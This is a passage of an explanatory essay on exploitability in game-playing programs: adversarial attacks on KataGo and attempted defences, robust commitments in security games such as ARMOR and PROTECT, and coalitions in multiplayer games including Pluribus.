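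People can also carry out the attack. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned it from the adversary's game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online, without computer help. Pelrine even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, and a human professional with that advantage would almost never lose. Other players have since used cyclic attacks against several other leading programs.

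Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited these weaknesses before. A designer who estimated the share of adaptive opponents from those years would have put it close to zero. Once the attack was public, anyone with enough skill at Go could copy it.

### Three attempts at a defence

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested whether deliberate effort could fix this weakness. They thought Go should be one of the easier settings in which to do this. The programs are far better than humans, an attacker can only make legal moves, and in a zero-sum game there is no basic conflict between resisting attacks and playing well. The cyclic attack is also so regular that a person can explain the defence to a novice.

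KataGo's developer, David Wu, had already begun the first defence. From December 2022, 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games started from hand-written positions with a cyclic attack under way, and the share later rose to a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against KataGo, even when KataGo used only 32 visits. But after more training against the defended networks, the adversary won 47% of games against KataGo using 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings.

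Tseng and colleagues attacked KataGo's December 2023 network, which came after a year of this defence. One adversary used another cyclic attack and won 65% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits. A second adversary found a new attack, the *gift attack*, and won 91% of games against KataGo at 512 visits, although 64 visits are already enough for superhuman play. In this attack, KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones. Normally KataGo could capture one stone back, but here that move is illegal because it would repeat an earlier board position. The gift attack works less well when KataGo searches more.

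Wu then added positions from both attacks to the training data. By May 2024 the cyclic adversary's win rate had dropped from 65% to 3%, and the gift adversary's from 91% to 0%. Tseng and colleagues then trained an older cyclic adversary against the May 2024 network. The adversary learned to capture a larger, oblong ring, and won 75% of games when the network used 4,096 visits and 56% when it used 65,536.

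The second defence alternated between training the defender and training the adversary for nine rounds. In each round, the defender trained on a mixture of self-play and games against the latest adversary, with the latter making up 18% of games, and then the adversary trained against the new defender. The defenders quickly learned to win more than 95% of games against the adversary they had just trained on, and with a modest amount of search they usually beat all the earlier ones too. But the ninth adversary still won 42% of games against the final defender when the defender searched with 65,536 visits.

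Tseng and colleagues also trained a fresh adversary, starting from an early version of the original one that didn't yet use the cyclic attack and giving it no access to the defenders from earlier rounds. With less than 5% of the final defender's training compute, it won 81% of games when that defender used 512 visits. It won only 4% when the defender used 4,096, so the nine rounds had made it considerably harder to find an attack that works against heavy search. The rounds had also weakened the defender somewhat in ordinary play. When both used 4,096 visits, the undefended network it started from won 66% of games against it.

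All nine adversaries captured rings, but they differed in details such as the size of the ring and the shape of the group inside it. A human who knows how to beat one version can almost certainly beat them all, whereas the defenders had to learn each version more or less separately.

The third defence was to use a *transformer*, the design behind language models, instead of a *convolutional* network like KataGo's. Each layer of a convolutional network combines information from neighbouring points. Wu suspected that such a network evaluates a group's safety by a local method that fails on large rings. For example, if it counts the empty points next to a group by passing totals from stone to stone, it may count the same points repeatedly as the totals go round the ring. A transformer can relate distant parts of the board directly.

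Tseng and colleagues therefore trained the first transformer-based Go program of professional strength. It won two of its three games against professionals, according to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*. The original adversary plays at a novice level and had never played against this program, yet it won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits. After further training, the adversary won 78% of games against the program at 65,536 visits. Pelrine also beat the program with a cyclic attack.

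So convolutional networks are not the only cause of the weakness, though their design may affect how severe it is. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) describes a hybrid of a convolutional network and a transformer that defends against the cyclic adversary better than a purely convolutional network does. Tseng and colleagues report that the hybrid is still vulnerable.

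KataGo has since moved to transformers too. The first official release to support them came out in July 2026, and self-play began switching to them in late August, according to the update log on KataGo's training site. The new networks are described there as stronger and more efficient, but the log includes no test against a freshly trained adversary. The 2024 transformer result is only weak evidence about them, because that program was trained for 563 GPU-days (days of computing on a single graphics processor), compared with about 41,500 for KataGo's May 2024 network.

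### Why self-play leaves holes

Some forms of self-play, such as counterfactual regret minimisation, provably approach an equilibrium. KataGo's training has no such guarantee, for several reasons.

A Go program trained by self-play learns only from positions that occur in its own games or that somebody adds by hand. Suppose a dangerous ring of stones appears in one self-play game in a thousand, and the program always misplays it. Correcting the mistake would raise its win rate in self-play by at most 0.1 percentage points, so training does little to correct it. An adversary who can create such a ring in every game can use the same mistake to win almost every time.

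Even when a ring appears, the opponent in self-play is a copy with the same blind spot. It may not try to capture the ring, and then the mistake doesn't affect the result of the game, so the result provides no signal for correcting it. Fictitious play avoids this in theory, because a full best response would include capturing the ring, but KataGo only improves gradually on what it already does. Tseng and colleagues suggest that playing a single opponent of identical strength and reasoning discourages exploration and can leave a program stuck.

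The third reason is that Go has far too many positions for the network to store a separate judgement of each, so it has to generalise. A method of judging groups that works in ordinary games but fails on those that form a ring will score very well in training. More exploration doesn't automatically fix this. In the nine-round defence, the defender faced cyclic attacks in a substantial share of its new games and still misjudged new variants.

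Perfect play in Go needs no randomisation because neither player has hidden information, so a lack of randomness doesn't explain why these programs lose to simple attacks. Their failure therefore differs from the endless cycling between strategies that can affect self-play in rock-paper-scissors or poker.

It is unclear how much each reason contributes. Tseng and colleagues argue partly by elimination. Several Go programs share the weakness, including one built on a transformer, and the main thing they still have in common is training by self-play. But all these programs also rely on deep neural networks, and the researchers do not rule out that a much deeper transformer or some other design would solve the problem.

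### Populations of opponents

One possible remedy is *population-based training*, in which a program practises against many different opponents instead of a copy of itself. Examples include the double-oracle method and DeepMind's StarCraft program AlphaStar, which trained in a league of agents. Wang and colleagues consider such methods promising but more computationally demanding.

In 2022, Pavel Czempin and Gleave tested the idea in two simple simulated environments. A new adversary needed more training to exploit a program that had trained against a varied population, and larger populations helped more. This is a partial remedy because it makes attacks harder but does not rule them out.

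The opponents in the population also have to use different kinds of attack. A thousand strong Go programs might all avoid building the small, surrounded groups that start a cyclic attack, because this is usually bad play. In the nine-round defence, the opponents all specialised in cyclic attacks and each was descended from the last, so they gave the defender little practice against anything else.

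Finding more varied attacks takes a lot of compute with current methods. Over the nine rounds, training the adversaries took 5,114 GPU-days, while training the defenders took 282. A method that found weaknesses with less compute would help defenders as well as attackers. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes one candidate, MADRID, which searches for situations in which a program plays badly. It doesn't require training an adversary and isn't tied to any particular program design.

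### Measuring robustness by the cost of an attack

Exact exploitability would be a poor guide in Go even if somebody could compute it, because it does not reflect how hard a weakness is to find. If a program always makes the same move in the same position, the best response can win every game by steering it into a single serious flaw, whether the flaw is obvious or would take centuries to find.

Tseng and colleagues therefore measure how much computing an attacker needs. For a program $\pi$ and a number $p$ between 0 and 1, their *training-compute robustness* is

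$$R_p(\pi) \;=\; \min \{\, C(\pi') : \pi' \text{ beats } \pi \text{ with probability at least } 1-p \,\},$$

where $C(\pi')$ is the compute needed to train the adversary $\pi'$, which may not use more compute per move than $\pi$ does. Dividing by the compute used to train $\pi$ gives a relative figure. At $p = 0.5$ this cannot exceed 100%, because an attacker can always repeat the program's own training and get an equal player. An attacker who can copy the program's weights doesn't even need to do that, and can win half the games at no training cost.

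The table gives the main results. The last column is the compute used to train the adversary, including any earlier adversary it started from, as a share of the compute used to train the victim.

| Victim | Victim's visits | Adversary's win rate | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| **KataGo, 2022** | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| **KataGo, December 2023 (gift attack)** | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| **KataGo, December 2023 (cyclic attack)** | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
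| **KataGo, May 2024** | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| **Nine-round defender (fresh adversary)** | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| **Nine-round defender (ninth adversary)** | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| **Transformer** | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The transformer's 467% doesn't mean that it was the most robust, because it had very little training and most of the adversary's compute had gone into learning to beat KataGo years earlier. Adapting the adversary to the transformer took about 410 GPU-days, less than it took to train the transformer.

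For the same reason, the total compute used for an attack can overstate how much someone needs if they start from a published adversary. The attack on the May 2024 network took only 293 additional GPU-days, or 0.7% of that network's training compute. A person who learns the trick from game records needs no compute. The work of an attack is therefore mainly in discovering the weakness, and only the first attacker has to do all of it.

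A successful attack sets an upper limit on the compute needed to beat a program, since another attack might need less, but a failed attack sets no lower limit. The original cyclic adversary made little progress for several hundred GPU-days, then abruptly found a strategy that worked against KataGo even when it used heavy search. Anyone who had stopped training the adversary early would have concluded that KataGo was much more robust than it was.

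Tseng and colleagues propose two other tests. Under the first, a program is *human-robust* if an ordinarily skilled person, taking over at moments chosen by an all-knowing observer, could not reliably do much better than the program. None of the defended programs passes, because an amateur could defeat the cyclic attacks by capturing the group inside the ring. The second test measures how quickly extra search removes a weakness. By this measure, the defended programs did fairly well against the gift attack but poorly against the strongest cyclic attacks.

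### Whether the goal failed or nobody had pursued it

One could conclude that low exploitability is an unrealistic goal. Go has simple rules and two players with strictly opposed interests, and people have spent years developing very strong programs for it. If designers cannot remove a weakness that amateurs understand from Go programs, they have little hope of doing so in more complicated settings.

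But KataGo's designers trained it to win games against itself, and its ratings came from games against other versions of KataGo. Until 2022, nobody had published a serious measurement of how badly it could lose to an opponent trained to beat it. On this reading, the cyclic attack supports the argument from poker, because designers risk this kind of failure when they judge a program by its record of wins and losses.

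The second reading fits the original attack better, because Wang and colleagues defeated a program whose designers had hoped low exploitability would follow from strength instead of designing for it. That reading explains the later defences less well, because Tseng and colleagues were trying to make the program robust and tested the result with new attacks. The failure of those defences is evidence against the premise that a designer can lower exploitability and check that it is low, at least in a game as large as Go and with the methods they used.

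This doesn't show that low exploitability is unachievable. The nine rounds of defensive training used only about 1% of the final defender's total compute, and the attacks did become harder at high levels of search. The researchers also didn't try the methods that had worked best in games with hidden information. DeepNash and Ataraxos, for example, approached equilibrium play in Stratego, but nobody has reported training an adversary against either of them on the scale of the KataGo attacks. A much better test would be to train a Go program of KataGo's strength with such a method, then attack it with as much compute as the KataGo attacks used.

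The attacks also rely on the victim staying fixed while the adversary trains. Tseng and colleagues suggest updating the program as attackers look for weaknesses, much as Libratus repaired its strategy each night. In their nine rounds, learning to resist a known adversary took between 8 and 85 GPU-days, while training each new adversary took between 238 and 1,195. A defender who notices attacks quickly could therefore repair each weakness with less compute than an attacker needs to find the next one. This would be a reasonable strategy for an online Go bot, where losing some games before each repair is acceptable, but not for a system in which the first successful attack would be a disaster.

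## Guarding targets when the attacker's gain is not the defender's loss

In poker and Go, one player's gain is the other's loss, so a player who limits the opponent's gain also limits their own loss. Attackers and defenders rarely value outcomes so symmetrically. An attacker may care about the resources an attack takes or its propaganda value, which can matter much less to the defender. A defender who wants to be hard to exploit therefore has to decide whether to minimise the attacker's gain or their own loss.

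The standard model is a *security game*. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2011) defines it as a game between an attacker, who strikes one of several targets, and a defender, who has too few guards for all of them and chooses at random which to protect. For each target, each side has one payoff if the target is guarded when attacked and another if it is unguarded. These payoffs can be any numbers, as long as guarding a target makes an attack there better for the defender and worse for the attacker.

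The defender usually moves first. An attacker can watch the patrols for weeks and learn how likely each target is to be guarded, though not where the guards will be on a particular day. Games in which one side commits to a strategy and the other responds are called *Stackelberg games*, and economists first used them to model competing firms. The usual solution is the strategy that is best for the defender, assuming the attacker plays a best response and breaks ties in the defender's favour.

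### One guard and two targets

Suppose there are two targets and one guard. An attack that meets the guard is worth 0 to both sides. An unguarded attack has these effects:

| | Attacker's gain | Defender's loss |
|---|---|---|
| **First target** | 2 | 2 |
| **Second target** | 1 | 5 |

Let $c$ be the probability that the guard is at the first target. The attacker expects to gain $2(1-c)$ by striking the first target and $c$ by striking the second. The defender expects to lose $2(1-c)$ in the first case and $5c$ in the second.

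The defender would much rather lose the first target, and can steer the attacker there by keeping $c$ just under 2/3, which makes that target slightly more attractive. The defender's expected loss is then only about 0.67. But this relies on knowing what the attacker wants. If the attacker strikes the second target instead, the expected loss is 3.33.

The defender can avoid relying on the attacker's motives by making its expected losses at the two targets equal. Setting $2(1-c) = 5c$ gives $c = 2/7$, and the expected loss is 10/7 (about 1.43) whichever target the attacker chooses. This is the maximin strategy, which minimises the defender's worst-case expected loss.

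| Guard at first target | Loss if attacker strikes first target | Loss if attacker strikes second target |
|---|---|---|
| **Just under 2/3** | 0.67 | 3.33 |
| **2/7** | 1.43 | 1.43 |

Protecting against a misjudged attacker therefore leaves the defender 0.76 worse off if the judgement was right and 1.90 better off if it was wrong. The two strategies have the same expected payoff if there is a 2/7 chance that the attacker will strike the second target regardless. A defender who knows the chance is higher should guard the second target all the time, and one who knows it is lower should steer. The maximin strategy is for a defender who can't estimate the chance.

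### The equilibrium strategy is no longer the safe one

Now suppose the attacker cannot observe how likely the guard is to be at each target, so both sides in effect choose at the same time. In the only Nash equilibrium, the guard is at the first target with probability 2/3 and the attacker strikes it with probability 5/7. Each side's probabilities make the other side's two options equally good, and the defender loses 1.43 on average.

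The maximin strategy guarantees the same figure, but with the equilibrium strategy the defender loses 1.43 only if the attacker happens to use the right odds. The attacker has no particular reason to, since both targets are worth the same to him. If he strikes the second target every time, the defender loses 3.33.

In a zero-sum game the equilibrium strategy and the maximin strategy are the same. Here they differ because they limit different quantities. The equilibrium strategy guards the first target 2/3 of the time, which holds the attacker's gain to 0.67, the lowest possible. The maximin strategy guards it 2/7 of the time, which holds the defender's worst loss to its lowest possible level but lets the attacker gain 1.43 by striking that target.

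*Competitive Safety Analysis* (Tennenholtz, 2011) proves that the two averages match in any game with two players and two choices each, provided that no choice is always worse than another, no two payoffs tie and the maximin strategy is random. In equilibrium, the attacker's odds must leave the defender indifferent between the two posts. An attacker who cared only about hurting the defender would use the same odds, so the defender does no better in equilibrium than against such an attacker. *Maximin play in completely mixed strategic games* (Pruzhansky, 2013) cites a similar result for larger games in which every player randomises over every choice.

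If the equilibrium strategy earns no more on average and can do much worse, it is hard to see why anyone should play it. Aumann and Maschler (1972), in *Some Thoughts on the Minimax Principle*, are mainly concerned with zero-sum games, but they also discuss an example of this kind. Ismail (2014), in *Maximin equilibrium*, gives an equivalent game, with the row player's payoff first:

| | Left | Right |
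|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 5, 1 | 1, 5 |
| **Bottom** | 1, 13 | 5, 1 |

In equilibrium, the row player chooses Top three quarters of the time and earns 3 on average, but would earn only 2 if the column player always chose Right. The maximin strategy, choosing Top half the time, earns 3 on average whatever the column player does. Ismail reports that Aumann and Maschler did not know what to recommend, though the maximin strategies seemed preferable to them. Aumann was firmer in 1985, writing of such games that "it is hard to see why the players would use their equilibrium strategies" (quoted in Hargreaves Heap and Seven, 2026, *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests*). Hargreaves Heap and Seven add that a player can work out a maximin strategy from the player's own payoffs alone, whereas finding an equilibrium requires knowing the opponent's.

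Ignoring the opponent's payoffs is also the main weakness of the maximin strategy. Ismail gives each player in the game a third choice. A player who picks it gets 0, and an opponent who picks anything else takes a tiny loss. The original equilibrium, with payoffs of 3 and 4, is still an equilibrium, but the maximin strategy is now to pick the new choice, which pays 0.

A defender who protects against every conceivable motive may use nearly all the available protection against an attack that nobody wants to make. Suppose no attacker would gain anything from striking a third target, but the defender would lose 100 if it were struck. The maximin strategy guards this target about 95% of the time, guards the second target the other 5%, and never guards the first.

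### When the defender doesn't know who is watching

Korzhyk and colleagues show that in many security games, the defender's best commitment is also an equilibrium strategy. In those games, police can choose a patrol strategy without having to guess whether an attacker has studied their patrols.

Their argument first replaces the defender's payoffs with the negatives of the attacker's, which makes the game zero-sum. This changes the attacker's equilibrium probabilities but not the defender's equilibrium strategies. In the two-target game, for example, the guard is at the first target 2/3 of the time in both versions, while the attacker's probability of striking it falls from 5/7 to 1/3. A defender's strategy is therefore part of a Nash equilibrium exactly when it minimises the attacker's best gain. It also follows that equilibria in security games are interchangeable, so the defender cannot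 pick the wrong one.

The second step brings in commitment. If a guard who can cover a set of targets can also cover any subset of it, then every best commitment is also a Nash equilibrium strategy. If each guard can cover any single target, there is normally only one such strategy. The defender can play it without knowing whether the attacker is watching.

Air marshals don't meet this condition, because a marshal cannot skip either leg of a round trip. Korzhyk and colleagues therefore tested many settings, generating 1,000 random games with ten targets for each setting. With a single attack, the commitment they computed was also an equilibrium strategy in more than 94% of games, even when guards had to cover fixed groups of targets.

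The result often fails when the attacker can strike several targets at once. In one of the paper's examples, the defender loses 11 if the attacker hits a sensitive target and still loses 10 if a guard is there. The defender loses 3 for a hit on either of two other targets if it is unguarded, and nothing if it is guarded. The attacker strikes two of the three targets. If the attacker can see the odds that each target is guarded, the defender should guard the sensitive target two thirds of the time, because this leads the attacker to strike the other two, for an expected loss of 5. If the attacker can't see the odds, guarding the sensitive target doesn't deter the attacker and reduces the loss by only 1, so the defender's equilibrium strategy leaves it unguarded, and the expected loss is 12.5.

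Even where the result holds, it addresses only the defender's uncertainty about whether the attacker is watching. In the two-target game, a defender who has misjudged the attacker's motives faces a loss of 3.33 under both the commitment and the equilibrium strategy.

### How small errors undo a commitment

In *Fragility and Robustness in Mean-payoff Adversarial Stackelberg Games*, Balachander, Guha and Raskin (2020) consider long-running games in which every payoff in the model may be wrong by up to $\delta$. In a zero-sum game, a strategy that guarantees $v$ in the model still guarantees at least $v - \delta$ in reality. The same is true of a maximin strategy in any game, since its guarantee already covers every response. But when the players' payoffs are not opposite, a small error can change the follower's best response. In one of their examples, errors of less than 0.6 in the follower's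 payoffs reduce the leader's result from 10 to 0.

The two-target game is just as sensitive to small changes. Suppose the defender guards the first target 66% of the time, and the second target is worth 1.1 to the attacker instead of 1. The attacker now prefers the second target, and the defender's expected loss rises from 0.68 to 3.30.

This is typical of randomised commitments. In *Pure or Unstable*, Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026) prove that if the leader's payoffs are drawn at random from a continuous distribution, then with probability one the best commitment either involves no randomisation or leaves the follower another best response that is worse for the leader. Payoffs in security games with many targets have more structure than random draws, so the theorem doesn't automatically cover them. But the mechanism is the same, in that a defender gets the most out of a commitment by pushing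 the attacker to the point of indifference.

The traditional reply is that the defender can move slightly away from an exact tie between targets and lose almost nothing. This works against an attacker who knows the odds exactly and never makes a mistake. *Beyond Best Response* (Rahman, Sayed and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who usually picks the better target but sometimes errs, and more often when the difference is small. However small the tendency to err, such an attacker splits evenly between targets that are exactly tied. At exactly 2/3 in the two-target game, the defender would therefore lose an average of 2, which is worse than the 1.43 that the maximin strategy guarantees.

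Rahman and colleagues found ties of this kind in models of two computer networks protected by decoys. The best commitment left five targets tied in one model, where the standard calculation overstated the defender's result by about half a point, and nine in the other, where it overstated the result by about 17 points. Commitments that allowed for mistakes did 46% to 175% better across 144 scenarios in which the defender had misjudged the attacker. The attackers were simulated, so these figures depend on how realistic the simulated errors are.

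Even an attacker who makes no mistakes may have watched too briefly to know the defender's true odds. *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation* (2019) shows that when the follower sees only a limited number of past moves, the best random commitment usually falls short of the payoff it would achieve against a fully informed follower, though not in zero-sum games. Suppose the defender guards the first target 60% of the time, which looks like a comfortable margin. An attacker who watches for ten days and takes the observed frequency at face value has a 38% chance of seeing the guard there on seven or more days, and will then strike the second target. The defender's average loss is 1.64, compared with 0.80 against an attacker who knows the true odds. If the attacker watches for 100 days, the loss falls to about 1. A defender who relies on steering the attacker is therefore better off when the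 attacker is well informed, whereas the usual worry is that the attacker will learn too much.

One remedy is to build in a deliberate margin. *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria* (2023) assumes that the attacker may choose any action whose payoff is within some small amount $\delta$ of the best, and that it will be the one the defender likes least. To rule out the second target in the two-target game, the first must be worth more than $\delta$ extra to the attacker, so $c$ has to stay just below $(2-\delta)/3$. The defender's loss is then about

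$$\frac{2 + 2\delta}{3}.$$

With no margin, the defender's loss is the original 0.67. A margin of 0.2 raises it to 0.80. At $\delta = 8/7$, the coverage has dropped to 2/7 and the loss has reached 1.43, so the defender is playing the maximin strategy. The margin therefore lets a defender choose how far to trust the model of the attacker, from fully at $\delta = 0$ to not at all at $\delta = 8/7$.

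Another remedy is to model the attacker's mistakes explicitly. The usual *quantal response* model makes the probability of striking a target proportional to $e^{\lambda U}$, where $U$ is the attacker's expected payoff there and $\lambda$ measures how reliably the attacker picks the better option. With $\lambda = 5$ in the two-target game, the best plan is to guard the first target about half the time. The attacker then strikes the second target about 8% of the time, and the defender loses 1.11 on average. This loss is smaller than under the maximin strategy if the model is roughly right, but the plan has no comparable guarantee. At this coverage, an attacker who always struck the second target would inflict an expected loss of 2.5.

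### Patrols at an airport and in harbours

Security agencies have used both kinds of commitment. ARMOR, which Pita, Jain and colleagues (2008) describe in *Deployed ARMOR Protection*, assigned police checkpoints to the roads into Los Angeles International Airport and dog patrols to its terminals. Each unit covered a single location, so the best commitment was also an equilibrium strategy. PROTECT uses a quantal response model to schedule patrols for the US Coast Guard, which cannot be everywhere around the clock and whose patrols attackers can observe (An, Shieh and colleagues, 2012, *PROTECT*). The system started in Boston in April 2011, then spread to New York in early 2012 and later to the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach, according to The Maritime Executive's *USC Engineered AntiTerrorism System Deployed at Ports of Los Angeles*.

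The Coast Guard called the Boston deployment a success, as Shieh, An and colleagues (2012) report in *PROTECT in the Ports of Boston, New York and Beyond*. The published evaluation compared PROTECT's schedules with schedules drawn up by people, and included an analysis by a team playing attackers. This evidence can show whether patrols became less predictable, but not whether any real attacker changed plans. The Coast Guard was also judging a system it had adopted, and some of its staff co-wrote the paper.

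Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2010) warn in *A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems* that the usual tests in computer science, such as running times and proofs of optimality, may be largely irrelevant to evaluating ARMOR. For example, a proof that 2/3 is the best coverage in the two-target game would be no evidence that the attacker values the targets at 2 and 1. *Security Applications* (2009) adds that ideal controlled experiments are often impossible once a system is in use, while laboratory experiments leave out features of the real problem.

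Counting attacks doesn't help much either, because they are rare. Suppose a port would suffer one attack every 50 years on average, and better patrols cut that rate in half. The chance of ten years without an attack rises only from 82% to 90%, so ten quiet years would be almost as likely if the patrols had achieved nothing. A fall in attacks at one port could also mean that attackers had gone elsewhere. In the two-target game, the best commitment moves the attack to the target where it does the defender less harm, but doesn't prevent it.

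Frequent, low-stakes offences would be easier to study. Bulinski and colleagues list similar systems for fare inspection on public transport and anti-poaching patrols. Inspectors or rangers could alternate between two kinds of schedule and count offences under each, though they would have to allow for offenders they missed and for offences that moved to other lines or other parts of the reserve.

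## Games with more than two players

Every finite game has a Nash equilibrium, but with more than two players, an equilibrium strategy no longer guarantees the equilibrium payoff, even if the game is zero-sum. If Alice, Bob and Candy play for money, what Candy loses may go to Alice, to Bob or to both. Alice and Bob can therefore share an interest in hurting Candy, whereas the players in a two-player zero-sum game have no interests in common.

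### Three lemonade stands

In their paper on the six-player poker program Pluribus, Brown and Sandholm (2019) use the Lemonade Stand Game to illustrate part of the problem. Each player picks a point on a ring and wants to be as far as possible from everyone else. Any even spacing of the players is an equilibrium, so there are infinitely many equilibria. If each player independently computes one of them and plays their part in it, the players will probably not end up evenly spaced.

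The original version, from Zinkevich, Bowling and Wunder (2011), in *The Lemonade Stand Game Competition*, makes it easy to work out the cost. Three stands choose among twelve spots around an island, numbered like a clock. A stand earns the distance to its neighbour on one side plus the distance to its neighbour on the other, so three stands at different spots earn 24 between them. (Two stands at the same spot earn 6 each and the third earns 12. If all three share a spot, each earns 8.)

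Players with stands at 12, 4 and 8 o'clock earn 8 each, and none of them can earn more by moving alone. The same is true of stands at 1, 5 and 9, and at 2, 6 and 10. But if Alice takes 12 o'clock from the first equilibrium, Bob takes 1 o'clock from the second and Candy takes 2 o'clock from the third, Alice and Candy earn 11 each, while Bob, between them, earns 2, the lowest payoff in the game. This cannot happen in a two-player zero-sum game, where equilibrium strategies are interchangeable.

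Bob can guarantee himself at least 6 on average, whatever the others do, by picking his spot uniformly at random. If all three players do this, they are in equilibrium and each earns 8 on average. But Alice and Candy can hold Bob to 6 by standing opposite each other, say at 12 and 6 o'clock, because he then earns exactly 6 wherever he goes and they share the other 18. This is also an equilibrium if Bob stands at 3 o'clock, for example. The same player can therefore earn different amounts in different equilibria, so the game has no single value.

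Nine teams entered programs in each of the 2009 and 2010 competitions. The programs played repeatedly and could communicate only through their choice of spots. Two stands were opposite each other in 67.6% of rounds in 2009 and 96.7% in 2010, compared with about 22.9% for random play. In a trial before the competitions, a program that never moved beat a variety of sophisticated ones. Such predictability would be a weakness in a two-player zero-sum game, but here it probably made the program easy for another to coordinate with.

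### The odd one out

Buck, Babyak and colleagues (2024), in *Synchronous vs. asynchronous coalitions in multiplayer games, with applications to guts poker*, analyse an even simpler game. Three players each choose heads or tails. If two match and the third does not, the odd one out pays 1 to each of the others. If all three match, nobody pays. One player's payoffs are as follows:

| The other two choose | Player chooses heads | Player chooses tails |
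|---|---|---|
| **Both heads** | 0 | −2 |
| **Both tails** | −2 | 0 |
| **One of each** | 1 | 1 |

Suppose all three toss fair coins. The other two both show heads a quarter of the time, both show tails a quarter of the time and differ half the time. The player's average payoff from choosing heads is therefore

$$\tfrac14 \cdot 0 + \tfrac14 \cdot (-2) + \tfrac12 \cdot 1 = 0,$$

and tails earns the same. Nobody can gain by changing strategy alone, so random play by all three is an equilibrium worth 0 to each player, with a NashConv of zero.

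However, if the other two always match each other, the random player disagrees with them half the time and loses an average of 1 per round. NashConv does not capture this loss because it lets only one player change strategy at a time. If only one of the other two starts showing heads every time, everyone's average stays at 0.

The random player isn't making a mistake, since no strategy guarantees a better average result. A player who chooses heads with probability $p$ loses $2(1-p)$ on average if the others both show heads and $2p$ if they both show tails. These losses add up to 2, so at least one of them is 1 or more. The security level is therefore −1, and random play attains it.

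The random player can lose even if the other two plan nothing. If each of them independently shows heads 60% of the time, the random player loses an average of 0.04 per round, although always choosing heads would earn 0.16. In a two-player zero-sum game, an opponent's departure from equilibrium can never reduce an equilibrium player's expected payoff, but with three players, one opponent's mistakes can benefit another at the equilibrium player's expense.

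How much coordination a coalition needs depends on whether the player it targets adapts. In a game where the odd one out pays 1 to each of the others, two players who agree in advance to show heads can take an average of 1 per round from a player with a fixed random strategy. But a player who notices will show heads too and lose nothing. To keep winning, the pair must be unpredictable and still match, which requires a shared coin. Buck and colleagues prove that without one, a player who knows both opponents' probabilities can always avoid losing on average. A system with a fixed strategy doesn't have this protection. In the reverse game, where the odd one out collects 1 from each of the others, even an adapting player loses 1 every round if one opponent always shows heads and the other always shows tails.

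*Securing Equal Share* (Ge, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studies the odd-one-out game as a majority vote, with the payoffs halved. Everyone choosing heads is also an equilibrium, and so is everyone choosing tails. A program that has learned through self-play to choose heads will lose every round to two opponents who have learned to choose tails, even though none of the three is trying to collude.

Ge and colleagues ask when a player can be sure of an equal share of the total in a symmetric game, which here means an average of at least 0. They show that in the worst case this requires all the opponents to use the same strategy and to change it slowly enough for the player to learn it. They argue that large gaming platforms meet these conditions. The argument from poker was attractive partly because the designer didn't need to know anything about the opponents, but in the majority vote a program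 has to find out what the others are doing before it can be sure of breaking even.

### Pluribus

Brown and Sandholm nevertheless successfully applied the methods from two-player poker to six-player no-limit hold'em. Their program, Pluribus, first computed a strategy for a simplified version of the game through self-play, using a form of counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR) that samples possible lines of play instead of going through all of them. This took eight days on one 64-core server, which would have cost about $144 to rent. The total of 12,400 core hours was about a thousandth of what Libratus had used.

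During play, Pluribus relied on this precomputed strategy mainly in the first betting round, and after that it searched for a better strategy for the situation it faced. With so many players, it could not look ahead to the end of every hand, so the search stopped early and assumed that each player would continue with either the precomputed strategy or one of three variants, which respectively folded, called and raised more often. An unbalanced strategy does badly against at least one of these four, which pushed the search towards balanced play. Before acting on its actual hand, Pluribus also worked out what it would do with every hand it might hold, so that its bets would not give its cards away.

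It played professionals in two formats, each lasting 10,000 hands:

| Format | Pluribus's winnings (mBB per hand) | Standard error | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Five professionals and one copy of Pluribus** | 48 | 25 | 0.028 |
| **One professional and five copies of Pluribus** | 32 | 15 | 0.014 |

Thirteen professionals took turns in the first format. In the second, Darren Elias and Chris Ferguson each played 5,000 hands. These figures include a statistical correction that removes much of the luck.

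Brown and Sandholm did not claim that Pluribus plays an equilibrium strategy. CFR's average strategies are guaranteed to approach an equilibrium only in two-player zero-sum games. With more players, CFR still keeps each player's regret low and learns to avoid actions that are worse than some alternative whatever the other players do, but neither property limits losses against new opponents. Nobody knows an efficient general method for computing an equilibrium in such games, and the Lemonade Stand Game suggests that playing an equilibrium strategy might be unwise even if someone found one. Brown and Sandholm therefore aimed for a program that "empirically consistently defeats human opponents" instead of a game-theoretic target.

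### Why poker may be unusually kind

Pluribus's results are good evidence that a program trained without a guarantee can beat experts who each play for themselves, but much weaker evidence that it can beat opponents who work together. Poker's rules forbid collusion, and in the first format the professionals played under aliases, did not know who else was taking part and shared $50,000 according to their individual results. These professionals also had much less opportunity to study the program than those who faced Libratus.

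In the format with five copies of Pluribus, the copies could have benefited from sharing the same habits, as two programs that both choose heads do in the majority vote. Brown and Sandholm point out that the copies could not intentionally collude, because Pluribus did not adapt or know who its opponents were. Shared habits are unlikely to explain the program's success, because it also won in the other format, where it was the only program at the table.

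Much of hold'em is also played between only two people. Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Reasoning* that most players fold in the opening round, so a large share of hands soon have only two players left. From then on, apart from the money already in the pot, whatever one player wins the other loses. Because one player normally takes the whole pot, players rarely gain by helping someone else unless they have secretly agreed to split their winnings.

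Such an agreement can be profitable. Buck and colleagues prove that in a three-player form of Guts, a simple poker game, two players who coordinate their choices can force the third to lose on average. If they have to randomise independently, they can't do this to a player who knows their probabilities. Pluribus's record therefore applies to tables where somebody enforces the ban on collusion, not to a website where one person might control two seats.

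### Games that split into pairs

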